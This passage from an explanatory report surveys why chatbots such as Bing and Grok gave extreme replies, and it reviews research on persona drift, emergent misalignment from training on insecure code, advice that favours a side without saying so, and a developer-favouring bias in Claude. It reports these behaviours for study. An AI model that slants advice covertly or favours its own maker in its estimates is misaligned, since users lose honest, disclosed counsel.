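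Microsoft gave its explanation in a blog post on 15 February 2023 about the chatbot's first week. It wrote that conversations of 15 or more questions could make the chatbot repetitive or provoke replies outside the tone the company had designed. Very long conversations could also confuse the model about which question it was answering. The model sometimes reflected the tone of the questions, too. Microsoft described this mirroring as an unintended fault, whereas the instructions that xAI blamed in July 2025 had told Grok to do it.

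Two days later, Microsoft limited each conversation to five turns (a turn being a question and a reply) and each user to 50 turns a day. After the fifth turn, the user had to start again with an empty context. Within a week Microsoft raised the limits to six and 60, and it raised them further over the following months. A five-turn limit would have prevented Roose's conversation. It offered less protection in cases like von Hagen's, where the hostile reply came quickly and drew on a web search.

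### Drift from the assistant character

Microsoft described when the chatbot went wrong but said little about what changed inside the model. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, offers a partial answer based on three models whose inner workings can be inspected.

Initial training on text teaches a language model to write in many voices, including those of villains, lovers and prophets. Later training teaches it to answer as a helpful assistant by default. The researchers had each model answer questions in 275 roles and recorded the numbers it computed while answering. They then found the direction in which these numbers differed most between roles. Roles such as consultant and evaluator lay near the usual assistant at one end, and roles such as ghost and hermit lay at the other. The position of a reply along this "assistant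 axis" measures how far the model has moved from its default character.

In simulated conversations, the models stayed close to the assistant character when users wanted help with programming or writing, but drifted away from it when users confided emotional troubles or pressed them to reflect on their own nature. Replies were more likely to be harmful the further the models were from that character. When the researchers kept the models' internal numbers within the range typical of the assistant, harmful replies to prompts that assigned the model a bad character fell by about half, with little loss of ability on other tasks. This suggests that the drift helps cause the harm.

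Roose's conversation included much of what moved the study's models away from the assistant persona, since he spent a good part of it asking about the chatbot's feelings and hidden nature. The study did not include Bing's model, so the match is only suggestive. It also indicates that length is an incomplete explanation, since a long conversation about a spreadsheet may be safer than a short one about whether the chatbot is secretly suffering.

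Drift explains the Grok incidents less well. The replies about South Africa and Musk often came after a single question, too soon for a gradual change, and Grok praised Musk in the tone of an ordinary helpful assistant. In July, Grok did take on another character, but its instructions had told it to adopt the tone of the thread.

Training can also change the default character. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws, then asked it ordinary questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these questions, about 20% of its replies were extreme, including admiration for Nazi leaders and arguments that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such replies to the same questions. Only the training had changed, so it must have been the cause. No comparable before-and-after test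 is public for Grok or Bing.

### Telling the three causes apart

A full transcript is the natural starting point because it shows how far the user led the chatbot towards the extreme statement. On X, it has to include the thread above the question. Even then, it leaves out the system prompt and often the search results the model read.

The next step is to ask the question again in a new conversation, with neutral wording. If the extreme reply comes back, the earlier turns and the user's phrasing were not needed to produce it. Swapping one name for another, as users did with Musk and Gates, also tests for a particular bias. Both tests require running each version several times.

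To separate the effects of the company's instructions from those of training, someone has to run the same model without the instructions. Companies can always do this. Outsiders sometimes can, through the interfaces that companies sell to software developers, though these may add their own instructions or provide a slightly different model. If the extreme replies vanish, the instructions were necessary for them, but a differently trained model might not have given such replies under the same instructions.

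The table applies these tests to the incidents. The November examples take two rows because the neutral and provocative questions support different conclusions.

| Incident | Did a neutral question draw the reply? | Did others get similar replies? | What happened with different instructions? | Best-supported cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing and Roose, 2023 | No, two hours of probing came first | Yes, in other long conversations | No public test | User's conversation, acting on a model prone to drift |
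| Bing and the film, 2023 | Yes, though the anger came after a dispute | Other users also met hostility | No public test | Training or instructions |
| Grok on South Africa, May 2025 | Yes, on unrelated subjects | Yes, including CNBC | Off-topic replies stopped | Company's instructions |
| Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025 | In some cases | Yes, many users | xAI traced the replies to particular lines | Company's instructions, often with hostile threads; role of training unknown |
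| Grok on Musk, neutral questions, November 2025 | Yes | Yes, including the Washington Post | The private version disagreed in one test | Something in Grok or its set-up on X, not the users |
| Grok on Musk, provocative questions, November 2025 | No | Yes, many users | No public test | Users for the subject, the same bias for the verdict |

The evidence is strongest for the May and July incidents, when xAI examined its own system and admitted a fault, though the public has only the company's word for what it found. The November incident is the least settled of the Grok incidents, because nobody outside xAI knows whether the bias came from the bot's instructions, the new model's training or its searches.

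Finding the cause does not fully settle who was responsible. Users who asked about Anne Frank are responsible for choosing to make a joke of her. But the company controls the instructions and the training, and decides whether a bot may post its replies in public. It is also responsible for an employee's unauthorised change if its checks allow the change to reach millions of people. xAI accepted this in May when it promised that no one could alter the prompt without review. Microsoft, too, shortened conversations even though it believed that most people would never encounter the behaviour.

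xAI was less forthcoming in November, when it replied to Engadget's questions about the praise and the deleted posts with the words "Legacy Media Lies". Deleting an embarrassing post keeps readers from seeing it, but also removes the thread that would show what led to it. xAI, which now uses the name SpaceXAI on the software site GitHub, has a public collection of prompts there for both the private assistant and the bot on X. After the July incident, Willison recommended updating this collection automatically whenever the company changes a prompt, which would let readers compare a strange reply with the instructions Grok had at the time.

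## Six models asked the same contested questions in four ways

A single reply may not show a chatbot's view, if it has one, even when no user has provoked it and there is nothing wrong with its instructions. "The model's view" on student debt could mean the side it picks when it has to choose, or the side its advice favours regardless of who is asking. The two can differ. ChatGPT-5.5 gave the whole £97 to charity when it decided alone, but advised people to give much less.

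In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) compared these meanings on 220 questions without an agreed answer. They used 50 questions each on public policy, moral dilemmas, social conventions and software choices, and 20 on how far people should rely on AI. They tested GPT-5.6 Terra, Grok 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and three open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect: Ministral 14B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen3.8-27B.

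For each question, the researchers wrote two opposing answers and used them in four kinds of request.

| Way of asking | What the model received |
|---|---|
| Forced choice | The question and both answers, with a request to come down on one side |
| Arguing a side | The question and one answer, with a request for the strongest case for it |
| Hypothetical | A question someone had put to the user, the answer the user leaned towards, and a request for help thinking it through |
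| Advice | The same, except that the user now had to make the decision |

In one hypothetical, someone asks the user whether it is acceptable to stand up as soon as a plane lands. In the advice version, the user's own plane has just landed.

Every request started a new conversation, so the forced choice could not influence the later replies. Pradhan and colleagues use "position" to mean the side a model picked under forced choice, without implying that the model believes it.

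### The two influence scores

Two other models rated how strongly each reply supported one answer or the other, from −4 to +4. The researchers adjusted the signs so that a positive score always meant support for the side the replying model had picked when forced to choose. The two raters' scores were within one point of each other 97.7% of the time, but nobody has compared them with human ratings.

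Each question produces a pair of scores, one for a user who leans towards the model's pick and one for a user who leans against it. Two measures follow from the pair:

model's own influence = (score when the user leans towards the pick + score when the user leans against it) ÷ 2

user's influence = (score when the user leans towards the pick − score when the user leans against it) ÷ 2

Suppose a model picks "do not cancel student debt". Its reply to a user who agrees scores +3, and its reply to a user who wants the debt cancelled scores −1. The model's own influence is (3 − 1) ÷ 2 = 1, and the user's is (3 + 1) ÷ 2 = 2. The replies centre on +1, slightly on the model's side, and the user's opinion moves them two points in either direction.

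| User leans towards the pick | User leans against it | Model's own influence | User's influence | What the model does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | −1 | 1 | 2 | Mostly follows the user |
| +4 | −4 | 0 | 4 | Agrees with everyone |
| +4 | +4 | 4 | 0 | Gives everyone its own pick |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Takes no side |

### Following the user, pushing a side or giving no verdict

When the researchers asked for a one-sided case, all six models argued for either side at nearly full strength. The user's influence averaged 3.87 out of 4, and the model's own influence was close to zero. The models differed much more when the user asked for help thinking a question through. The table gives the results for the hypothetical policy questions. The fourth column shows how strongly each model supported its own pick when forced to choose, also out of 4.

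| Model | Model's own influence | User's influence | Strength of forced choice | Replies without a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 14B | 0.30 | 3.04 | 2.84 | 25% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.25 | 2.84 | 2.69 | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.19 | 2.75 | 2.76 | 5% |
| Grok 4.6 | 1.52 | 1.41 | 3.37 | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 1.96 | 89% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0.04 | 0.64 | 3.03 | 88% |

Ministral, Qwen and GPT mostly followed the user's view. Grok argued for its own position far more than the others did. All six of Grok's replies on student debt began with "No", whether the user was for or against cancelling the debt.

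Pradhan and colleagues describe Grok as overriding the user, but this description fits only some of the questions. Adding and subtracting Grok's two influence scores gives an average of +2.9 for users who shared its pick and +0.1 for users who did not. Since Grok almost always reached a verdict, the +0.1 must come from a mix of replies that contradicted users who disagreed with its pick and replies that agreed with them.

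Sonnet and Muse usually gave no verdict, and their advice looks almost identical in the table. When forced to choose, however, Muse took a strong position on 73% of the policy questions and Sonnet on 4%. Muse therefore had many more definite picks than Sonnet that its advice did not reveal. Anthropic probably intended Sonnet's restraint, since the company has described training Claude towards traits such as informing people without challenging their existing beliefs.

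All six models ran with the same one-line system prompt, so the differences come from the models themselves. Lack of ability doesn't explain the differences, because the models successfully argued either side. Pradhan and colleagues conclude that training determines how much a model's pick affects its advice, whether or not the company intended it. A commercial chatbot also runs with instructions from its company, which could change these results.

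Every model favored its own side more than four times as strongly on moral dilemmas as on public policy. When the user had to make the decision, the user's influence fell by about half a point on average, while the model's own influence stayed about the same. The researchers suspect that the higher stakes explain this, but they used only one template for each way of asking, so the wording may have contributed.

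Companies often test for political bias by asking a model to argue each side of an issue and comparing the responses. All six models would do well on this test, so doing well is weak evidence of balanced advice.

### Advice that favours a side without saying so

Users can allow for an adviser's opinion more easily if the adviser states it. Pradhan and colleagues therefore had two models classify whether each reply criticised the user's position one-sidedly and whether it presented any view as the model's own. In the hypothetical cases, 31% of replies were one-sidedly critical, and 85% of those disclosed no view as the model's own. Sonnet disclosed one in 42% of its one-sidedly critical replies, and each of the other five models did so in 9% or fewer.

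Replies criticised users who leaned against the model's pick more often (46%) than users who leaned towards it (16%). But about a quarter of the critical replies (16 out of every 62) went to users who already agreed with the model's pick. In those replies there was no competing view to hide. The criticism may have been a test of the user's reasoning, which is a normal way to help someone think.

Some of the disagreement counted as undisclosed was also easy to notice. Grok's "No" counts as undisclosed because Grok did not present it as its own opinion, but a user who favours cancelling student debt would easily notice the disagreement. The user can't tell from such a reply that other models would answer differently.

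A slant is harder to notice in a reply that looks balanced. One user leaned towards thanking everyone on a group email. Sonnet offered "a few things to weigh", including that the message would notify ten people and be of no use to most of them. Sonnet told another user, who leaned against replying to everyone, that this instinct was generally right. Both replies scored +2.5, so the user's opinion didn't affect the score.

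This may just be good advice. A thank-you to ten people is probably a nuisance, and a seatbelt sign is a reason to stay seated. If one side has better arguments, a competent adviser will tend to favour it both when forced to choose and when giving advice. The influence scores cannot show whether a model favours a side because of bias or because it judges that side's arguments to be better.

Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, avoided this problem by varying a detail that should make no difference. In their prompts, a user considering an investment in a particular company asked how likely the "AI bubble" was to burst. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic, its developer, than when it was OpenAI. The user's choice of investment does not affect the bubble's chances of bursting, so better arguments cannot explain the difference. Claude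 often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely acknowledged that its estimate was biased.

GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against its maker, Google. Many of the biases Betley and colleagues found were small. They also developed most of their tests on Claude, so the results are a poor basis for ranking companies.

An undisclosed slant does not necessarily change what people think. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) had American voters discuss policy issues with models. They detected no effect on attitudes in ordinary conversations, and their results rule out even the smallest effect they had decided in advance to treat as meaningful. When they told a model to argue for one side, attitudes moved over 10 percentage points further than in ordinary conversations. However, Pradhan and colleagues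 found that slant was weakest on policy. Moral advice has a stronger slant, and participants in the experiments by Landes and colleagues moved towards the moral advice they read.

### Reading and altering a model's activations

A model that follows the user might have no position of its own, or have one that does not affect its reply. To find out which, Pradhan and colleagues examined activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They could do this only for the three open-weight models.

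They recorded each model's activations as it read a request, and noted whether the request matched or opposed the model's forced choice. Then they trained a probe, a simple statistical classifier, to distinguish the two cases using only the activations. They tested it on questions that were not in its training data.

On public policy questions, the probe was right 88% of the time for Ministral, compared with 53% for a baseline. Ministral's replies to these questions followed the user closely, so its activations contained information about its own pick that its advice barely showed. A probe trained on one way of asking also worked on the others, even when the model was arguing an assigned side.

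A probe can detect information that plays no part in producing the reply, so the researchers altered the activations to see whether the advice changed. They calculated the average difference between the activations for requests that matched the model's pick and those that opposed it, then shifted the activations along this difference, away from the model's own side.

The push reversed the advice of two of the three models. Qwen's hypothetical replies went from an average of +1.29, favoring its own pick, to −1.76, favoring the other side. Ministral's also reversed, while Muse's hardly moved. Half the push had a smaller effect, and an equally large push in a random direction did almost nothing. The same push barely changed the arguments the models wrote for an assigned side, so the information seems to affect their advice but not those arguments.

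Reversing the difference changed the replies, but erasing it did not. The researchers suspect this is because the models store the same information in several places. Until that is confirmed, the experiment shows that altering these activations can change the advice, but not that the advice normally depends on them.

Another reason for caution is that the researchers had to exclude about half of Ministral's replies under the full push because they were garbled, although the weaker push moved the readable replies in the same direction. The probe may also partly detect how close the model is to its usual assistant character, which Anthropic's researchers located in a similar way. The study has no such evidence for GPT, Grok or Claude, so it can't show whether Grok's blunt verdicts and Sonnet's refusals to give a verdict come from the same kind of process.

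### The political compass study of 2024

Researchers had noticed much earlier that forcing a model to choose affects its answers. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, examined the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with 62 statements such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents can agree, strongly agree, disagree or strongly disagree, but they can't choose a neutral option. Of 12 earlier studies that gave the test to language models, 10 had pressed the models to pick one of the options.

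Röttger and colleagues first asked the models without forcing them to choose. All ten models failed to pick an option for at least about a quarter of the statements, and three of the four GPT models never picked one. In a sample of 100 such replies, 95 stressed that the model could not express an opinion, and most presented arguments for both sides. Forcing these models to choose shows which side they pick under pressure, but not that they would normally pick neither.

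Small changes in wording also changed some answers. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 for its "view", "thoughts" or "opinion" on the same 62 statements, and varied the wording in other small ways, it gave contradictory answers on 23. Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, gave contradictory answers on 14.

Finally, the researchers had these two models write free text, such as a blog post, instead of choosing an option. On about a third of the statements, a model that had mostly agreed in the multiple-choice version now mostly disagreed. Both versions pressed the models to take a clear stance, so the difference shows the effect of the answer format, not of freedom to stay neutral. All the changes went from agreement to disagreement, which looks more like a tendency to tick "agree" on questionnaires than like opinions changing at random.

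Those models are old now, and later studies conflict on how much the format matters. *GYROval* (2026) cites one study in which models' survey answers looked close to random once the researchers corrected for the order and labels of the options, and another in which the answers were fairly consistent between multiple-choice and open questions.

### Whether models have views

One possible conclusion is that models have no real views, because they produce whatever answer the wording and setting make likely. The contradictions in the political compass study support this, as do the reversals under pressure that Nogueira and colleagues found.

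Newer models' answers still depend heavily on the setting. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same choices to make while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. For one of the five, Llama 3.3 70B, changing the task significantly altered preferences between countries in 37% of comparisons, while paraphrasing the question did so in 10%. Asking without a task also gave distinctive results, so answers to a bare question are not free of context either.

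Models' choices can also be inconsistent. Someone who would rather have a week in a plain hotel than £500 should also prefer a week in a better hotel to the £500. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this consistency by comparing seven increasingly attractive versions of an outcome with a fixed alternative. In 41% of these series, GPT-5.4 never became less likely to choose the outcome as it improved. The figure was 59% when the model reasoned before answering. The test is strict because one small drop anywhere in a series counts as a failure, but both figures are low for a model that supposedly has settled values.

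The other conclusion is that models do have views, but some ways of asking hide them. Pradhan and colleagues asked each model every forced-choice question six times, and the answers split evenly in only 13 of 1,320 combinations of model and question. Random answers would have split evenly in about 31% of combinations, or more than 400. The picks were clearly not random, although repeating one wording cannot show that they would stay the same under another.

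Aldahoul and colleagues asked models to answer political survey questions as an American voter, then changed the phrasing or dropped the role. Among the 33 models that answered enough questions to compare, agreement with the original answers averaged about 0.7 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Several models declined to take a position when asked to answer "as an LLM", which fits the idea that some ways of asking hide an existing political lean.

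Training appears to create much of this lean. Aldahoul and colleagues compared three models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The models were mostly near the political centre before this training, and afterwards all three answered much like strong Democrats.

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) found signs that models can have definite leanings on some questions and none on others. They asked 24 models which of two values, such as privacy and truthfulness, mattered more. When the models could also answer "equal" or "depends", each did so in 48% to 100% of comparisons. For Llama 3.1 405B, leaving out these undecided comparisons raised the correlation between its stated priorities and its choices in concrete dilemmas from about 0.2 to 0.7. The answers it gave when forced to pick one value had mixed real priorities with choices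 that meant very little.

The evidence therefore favours a limited form of the second conclusion. Many models have repeatable leanings on many contested questions, and their advice does not always show them. But these leanings are less stable than what people usually call a view, and some models may have little leaning on some subjects, such as Sonnet on public policy.

### What a single forced answer can support

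A single published answer to a "pick one" question may not be the model's usual answer, and even an answer that never varies may result from the question's layout. Aldahoul and colleagues dropped one model, an early version of Mistral Nemo without assistant training, because it chose whichever option came first, "support" or "oppose", on every question. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, also found that order had large effects on several of the 20 models they tested, and had to correct for them. An answer that stays the same when the question is repeated, reworded and reordered is good evidence of a leaning in that setting. It does not show how strong the leaning is, or whether the model would have answered "it depends" if it could.

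How well a forced answer predicts advice depends on the model. On policy questions, the side Ministral picks when forced predicts little about the advice a user will get, because Ministral will probably support whatever she already thinks. Grok's forced answer is more predictive because Grok may well argue against a user who disagrees with it, though on some questions it will take her side.

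## What users do when they doubt an answer

A user who distrusts a chatbot's answer may say so in the next message, so real conversations record some of the doubt that most experiments on advice leave out. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) examined 489,283 pairs of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message, taken from two collections of English conversations. ShareChat contains conversations that users of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity had shared publicly, and WildChat contains ChatGPT conversations that users had agreed to give to researchers.

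### Accepting, checking and challenging

Suppose a chatbot tells someone that, according to an agency's official notice, applications close on Friday. The table shows how Biswas and Lin would label three possible replies.

| Label | What the user does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting | Carries on without questioning the answer | "Then help me with the cover letter." |
| Checking | Asks for evidence, grounds or confirmation, without offering a different answer | "Where does it say that?" |
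| Challenging | Disputes the answer or offers a correction | "The notice says Monday." |

A user's reply that asks for a source and also offers a correction counts as a challenge, even if the correction is wrong. Scrutiny consists of checking and challenging.

In 368,644 of the pairs, the answer contained something to check and the user's reply engaged with it. Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of these pairs (30.3% in ShareChat and 25.2% in WildChat). So users fairly often express doubt about an answer, but a check here means asking the same chatbot, which is not an independent source.

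### Claims of authority without links

A user can check an answer more easily if it includes a link. Biswas and Lin found that 31.9% of the answers they searched used language that invokes an outside authority, such as "research suggests" or a mention of experts or reports. Only 1.33% contained a written-out web address, and answers that invoked an authority were hardly more likely than others to include one.

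The ratio of 24 to 1 is too high because the search also flagged phrases that did not really invoke an authority. A person checked about 20 of the flagged answers and found that roughly two-thirds had been flagged correctly. If that share holds for the whole collection, about 21% of answers invoke an authority, or 16 for every answer with a web address.

The saved conversations also leave out some of what users saw on screen. Perplexity, a search service, shows its sources, yet only 0.5% of its answers in the data contain a web address. Some of its sources are saved in a separate part of the record, which ChatGPT and Gemini conversations lack. The true share of answers with a link is therefore probably higher than 1.33%, though nobody knows by how much.

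### Which answers people question

Biswas and Lin compared answers with and without features such as an expression of uncertainty, a refusal of some part of the request, or a display of the model's reasoning. They report the comparisons as relative risk ratios. For challenges, the ratio is

relative risk ratio = challenges per acceptance with the feature ÷ challenges per acceptance without it

after adjusting for differences in things like the model and the length of the answer. When people were seeking information, the ratio for refusals was 2.93. If ordinary answers drew 20 challenges for every 100 acceptances, similar answers containing a refusal would draw about 59. This doesn't make a challenge 2.93 times as likely. Leaving checks aside, the share of challenges would rise from 17% (20 of 120) to 37% (59 of 159), so it would roughly double.

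| Feature of the answer | Task | Ratio for checking | Ratio for challenging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Seeking information | 1.83 | 2.93 |
| Refusal | Technical help | 1.30 | 0.90 |
| Uncertainty | Seeking information | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Uncertainty | Technical help | 1.08 | 0.86 |
| Displayed reasoning | Seeking information | 1.23 | 1.38 |
| Displayed reasoning | Writing | 1.35 | 1.50 |

The two ratios for refusals in technical help are too uncertain to distinguish from 1, which would mean no difference.

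Biswas and Lin emphasise that when a chatbot expressed uncertainty in technical help, users were more likely to check its answer and less likely to challenge it. The difference was mostly in the challenges, as the increase in checks was small and statistically borderline. Users may find less to contradict in "this may be a driver problem" than in "this is a driver problem".

Whether a chatbot shows its reasoning has no consistent link with whether users doubt its answers. In ShareChat, users checked and challenged answers more often when the reasoning was shown, but in WildChat they challenged those answers less often and checked them about as often as other answers. The two collections differ in their users, their models and what they preserve, so showing the reasoning may have little to do with either result.

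Users also checked and challenged answers containing a web address more often, with ratios of 1.73 and 1.86 respectively after adjustment for the platform. A user who has already asked for a source is more likely to get a link and may well keep asking questions, so this pattern doesn't show that links make people doubtful. Sources did, however, help people reject wrong answers in the Theta experiment.

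None of these features predicts well what a particular user will do. Biswas and Lin tested how well they could tell the three kinds of reply apart in conversations they had set aside, using a score on which guessing gets 0.5 and perfect sorting gets 1. They scored 0.55 using the features of the answer and 0.59 using the topic, the type of request and the position in the conversation. Using everything together, they scored 0.62.

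### Conversations full of doubt

Some users question answers far more often than the 28.7% average. Biswas and Lin looked at the 18,847 conversations that had at least five answers with something to check. In the most sceptical tenth of these, users questioned more than 70% of the answers.

If every answer had the same 28.7% chance of drawing a question, fewer than 3% of five-answer conversations would reach that level by luck, and longer ones would do so even less often. Highly sceptical conversations were also more common when people started by asking for technical help (14.0%) or information (12.4%) than for help with writing (5.2%).

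The next table shows what users did after each kind of reply. The last column covers messages that did not engage with anything checkable.

| Previous reply | Accepted next | Checked next | Challenged next | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting | 64.8% | 8.2% | 10.1% | 16.9% |
| Checking | 43.8% | 21.9% | 17.4% | 16.9% |
| Challenging | 39.9% | 10.4% | 34.6% | 15.0% |

Users who had just challenged an answer were more than three times as likely to challenge the next one as users who had accepted. One challenge might lead to another, or some conversations might contain many challenges throughout. When Biswas and Lin shuffled the order of replies within each conversation, about three-quarters of the extra repetition of challenges and about four-fifths of the extra repetition of checks remained, so the order of replies explains only a small part of it. The rest could come from a suspicious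 user, a hard subject or a chatbot that kept making mistakes, but the study cannot show which.

After challenging an answer, about 40% of users accepted the next one. The chatbot may have corrected a mistake, persuaded them to drop a valid objection, or agreed with a mistaken one.

### What the transcripts miss

A user who checks an answer elsewhere and then asks the chatbot about something related counts as accepting it, because the transcript shows no objection. So does a user who ignores the answer without saying so. A user who gives up and closes the window isn't counted, since the study includes only answers that drew a reply. The accepting label is therefore much weaker evidence of reliance than a participant's final answer in an experiment.

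The conversations are also atypical. People may share a conversation because it went unusually well or because they caught the chatbot in an absurd mistake, and conversations shared for the second reason would raise the rate of challenges.

A language model assigned the labels, and one person reviewed a sample of them without seeing the model's choices. The reviewer agreed with 92% of the challenges, 89% of the checks and 81% of the acceptances. No second person labelled the same messages, so it is unknown whether people would agree on the line between checking and challenging. No one measured how many checks and challenges the model missed. Because the reviewer disagreed with almost a fifth of the sampled acceptances, the true rate of scrutiny could be several points away from 28.7%.

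### Questioning and fact-checking in Claude

Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) counts similar behaviour in 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026. A model classified each conversation by whether it contained habits that Anthropic regards as signs of skilled use. The table includes three of these habits and separates out the 12.3% of conversations in which Claude produced something like a document, a program or an interactive tool.

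| What the user did | All conversations | Claude produced a document, program or tool | Claude did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointed out missing context | 20.3% | 15.8% | 21.0% |
| Questioned the reasoning | 15.8% | 13.0% | 16.2% |
| Checked facts | 8.7% | 5.5% | 9.2% |

Anthropic's figures are lower than the 28.7% that Biswas and Lin found, even though Anthropic counts whole conversations, which give a user several chances to question an answer, and Biswas and Lin count single replies. This is probably because Anthropic's definitions are narrower. Biswas and Lin count any proposed correction or alternative as a challenge, whereas Anthropic looks for users who question reasoning that doesn't hold up or check claims that matter. The users also differ, so the figures do not show that people doubt Claude less than other chatbots.

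People questioned Claude less when it produced a finished piece of work. Anthropic suggests that polished work may seem not to need checking, and that users may test it elsewhere, for example by running the program. Facts may also matter less in some of these tasks, such as designing the look of a web page.

Users questioned the chatbot's reasoning in 17.9% of conversations in which they built on its earlier replies, and in 3.2% of the others. Anthropic recommends staying in the conversation partly because of this link. But questioning an answer also continues the conversation, so the link does not show that longer conversations make people more critical.

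### How often people open the sources

Browsing records can show checking that doesn't appear in chat transcripts. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) followed 900 American adults who had agreed to let the Pew Research Center, a US research organisation, track their browsing in March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, a model-written summary above the ordinary results.

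| What people did next | Pages with an AI Overview | Pages without one |
|---|---|---|
| Opened a source cited in the summary | 1% | – |
| Opened an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) found that 88% of the summaries cited at least three sources, so people rarely lacked one to open. The researchers could match clicks only to the first three sources, so they may have missed a few clicks. They also determined which pages had a summary by repeating the March searches in April, and Google may have shown something different the first time.

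Google is more likely to show a summary for questions and longer searches, which might lead to fewer clicks even without one. The difference in clicks remained when Chapekis and colleagues adjusted for these features and for each person's habits. It is still only a correlation, because Google did not choose at random which searches got a summary.

ChatGPT users seldom followed links either. Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, used records of Americans' desktop browsing from October 2024 to July 2025. People went from ChatGPT to an outside website in 5.4% of 409,133 sessions, compared with 31.1% of Google searches. In about three-quarters of the households that used ChatGPT, nobody went from it to an outside website during the ten months. In July 2025, the only month with good records of individual messages, users visited an outside website after 1.3% of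 messages.

These rates don't measure how often users check answers. Many ChatGPT sessions, such as those spent drafting an email, involve no web search and offer no link, and a person who follows a link may want to buy something. It is also unclear which service the comparison favours, because a ChatGPT session can contain many messages while a Google search is a single request. The monthly rate for ChatGPT rose from about 2.6% to a peak of 6.7% as OpenAI extended web search to more users, and it may have changed since.

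### What people say they do

Surveys suggest that people click links in AI answers much more often than Pew's records show. In Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), a survey in six countries, 33% of people who had seen AI answers in search results said they always or often clicked the links, and another 37% said they sometimes did. If "always or often" means half the time and "sometimes" means one time in ten, people would open a link for about 20% of the answers they saw (0.33 × 50% + 0.37 × 10%). Pew's records show 1%, or 9% counting clicks on ordinary search results on the same page.

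Part of the gap may arise because the survey counts each person once, whereas the browsing data count each visit and so give more weight to people who search often. The two sources also cover different countries and dates. But these differences seem too small to explain the whole gap. People probably remember the times they clicked better than the many times they didn't, and some may give the answer that sounds responsible. The browsing records are therefore better evidence of how often people open sources.

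Two other surveys found lower figures. *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) is a comment piece on an Ipsos survey for a publishers' association, which has an interest in the subject. One in four ChatGPT users in the UK said they click through to links. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low* reports on a Reuters Institute survey in 27 markets, in which 4% of all respondents said they always or often click from chatbots to original sources. That share is low partly because it includes people who do not use chatbots for news. Surveys are more useful for learning why people click, which browsing records cannot show. When chatbot users in the Reuters Institute survey did click, 44% said they wanted to verify facts.

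Leaving a source unopened can be sensible. Someone who asks how many grams are in an ounce has little reason to read three web pages about it. Appropriate reliance would require people to open sources more often when the answer is wrong or when a mistake would have serious consequences, but neither the surveys nor the browsing data show whether they do.

### Checking outside the conversation

People can also check an answer without clicking its links. Shi and colleagues found that 79% of ChatGPT sessions had a visit to or from Google, Bing or Yahoo within half an hour. Many of these searches were probably unrelated to the chatbot's answer, but some may have been checks that would not be included in counts of link clicks or replies.

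For Anthropic's *How people check Claude's work*, an AI interviewer asked 129 people who had signed up for the company's courses how they judged Claude's answers. Just over half described comparing an answer with something outside the conversation, such as a source document, their own data, a test, another person or another AI. Most of the 129 had used AI daily for at least six months, and they were describing their own habits, so the proportion among ordinary users is probably lower.

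Interviewees most often named a lack of expertise as the obstacle to checking Claude's answers, although Anthropic had expected the main obstacle to be a lack of time. Some non-programmers could not tell whether Claude's code was good. One person watched gardening videos to learn enough to judge its advice about plants. People also gave 18 accounts of errors they had missed, and half of those people had since changed how they worked, for example by making Claude quote its source before recommending anything.

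## Which checks separate right answers from wrong ones

A check is useful only if right and wrong answers tend to produce different results. A calculator is a good check on a chatbot's arithmetic because a wrong total almost never matches the calculator's. Asking the chatbot to rewrite its answer more neatly is a useless check because it can do this equally well whether the answer is right or wrong, though the user may feel surer afterwards.

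Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes this exact:

odds after passing = odds before × (share of right answers that pass ÷ share of wrong answers that pass)

Suppose an answer has an 80% chance of being right. If 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones pass a check, passing raises that chance to about 92%. If 90% of wrong answers pass too, the chance stays at 80%.

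### "Are you sure?"

The easiest check is to ask the chatbot whether it is sure. Lee (2026) tried this in *Room to Reconsider* on four small open-weight models, using multiple-choice questions mostly on school and university subjects. Each model picked one of four options, received a challenge that gave no reason to doubt the answer, wrote a reply and picked again.

The cave rate, k, is the share of right answers that the model abandons when challenged. The correction rate, c, is the share of wrong answers that it repairs. If a is the share of questions it got right at first, it repairs c of the remaining 1 − a and loses k of the a:

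change in accuracy = (1 − a)c − ak

Setting the change to zero and solving for a gives the accuracy at which the challenge neither helps nor hurts:

break-even accuracy = c ÷ (c + k)

On average, the challenge raises a model's accuracy if that accuracy starts below this level and lowers it if it starts above, because a more accurate model has more right answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to correct.

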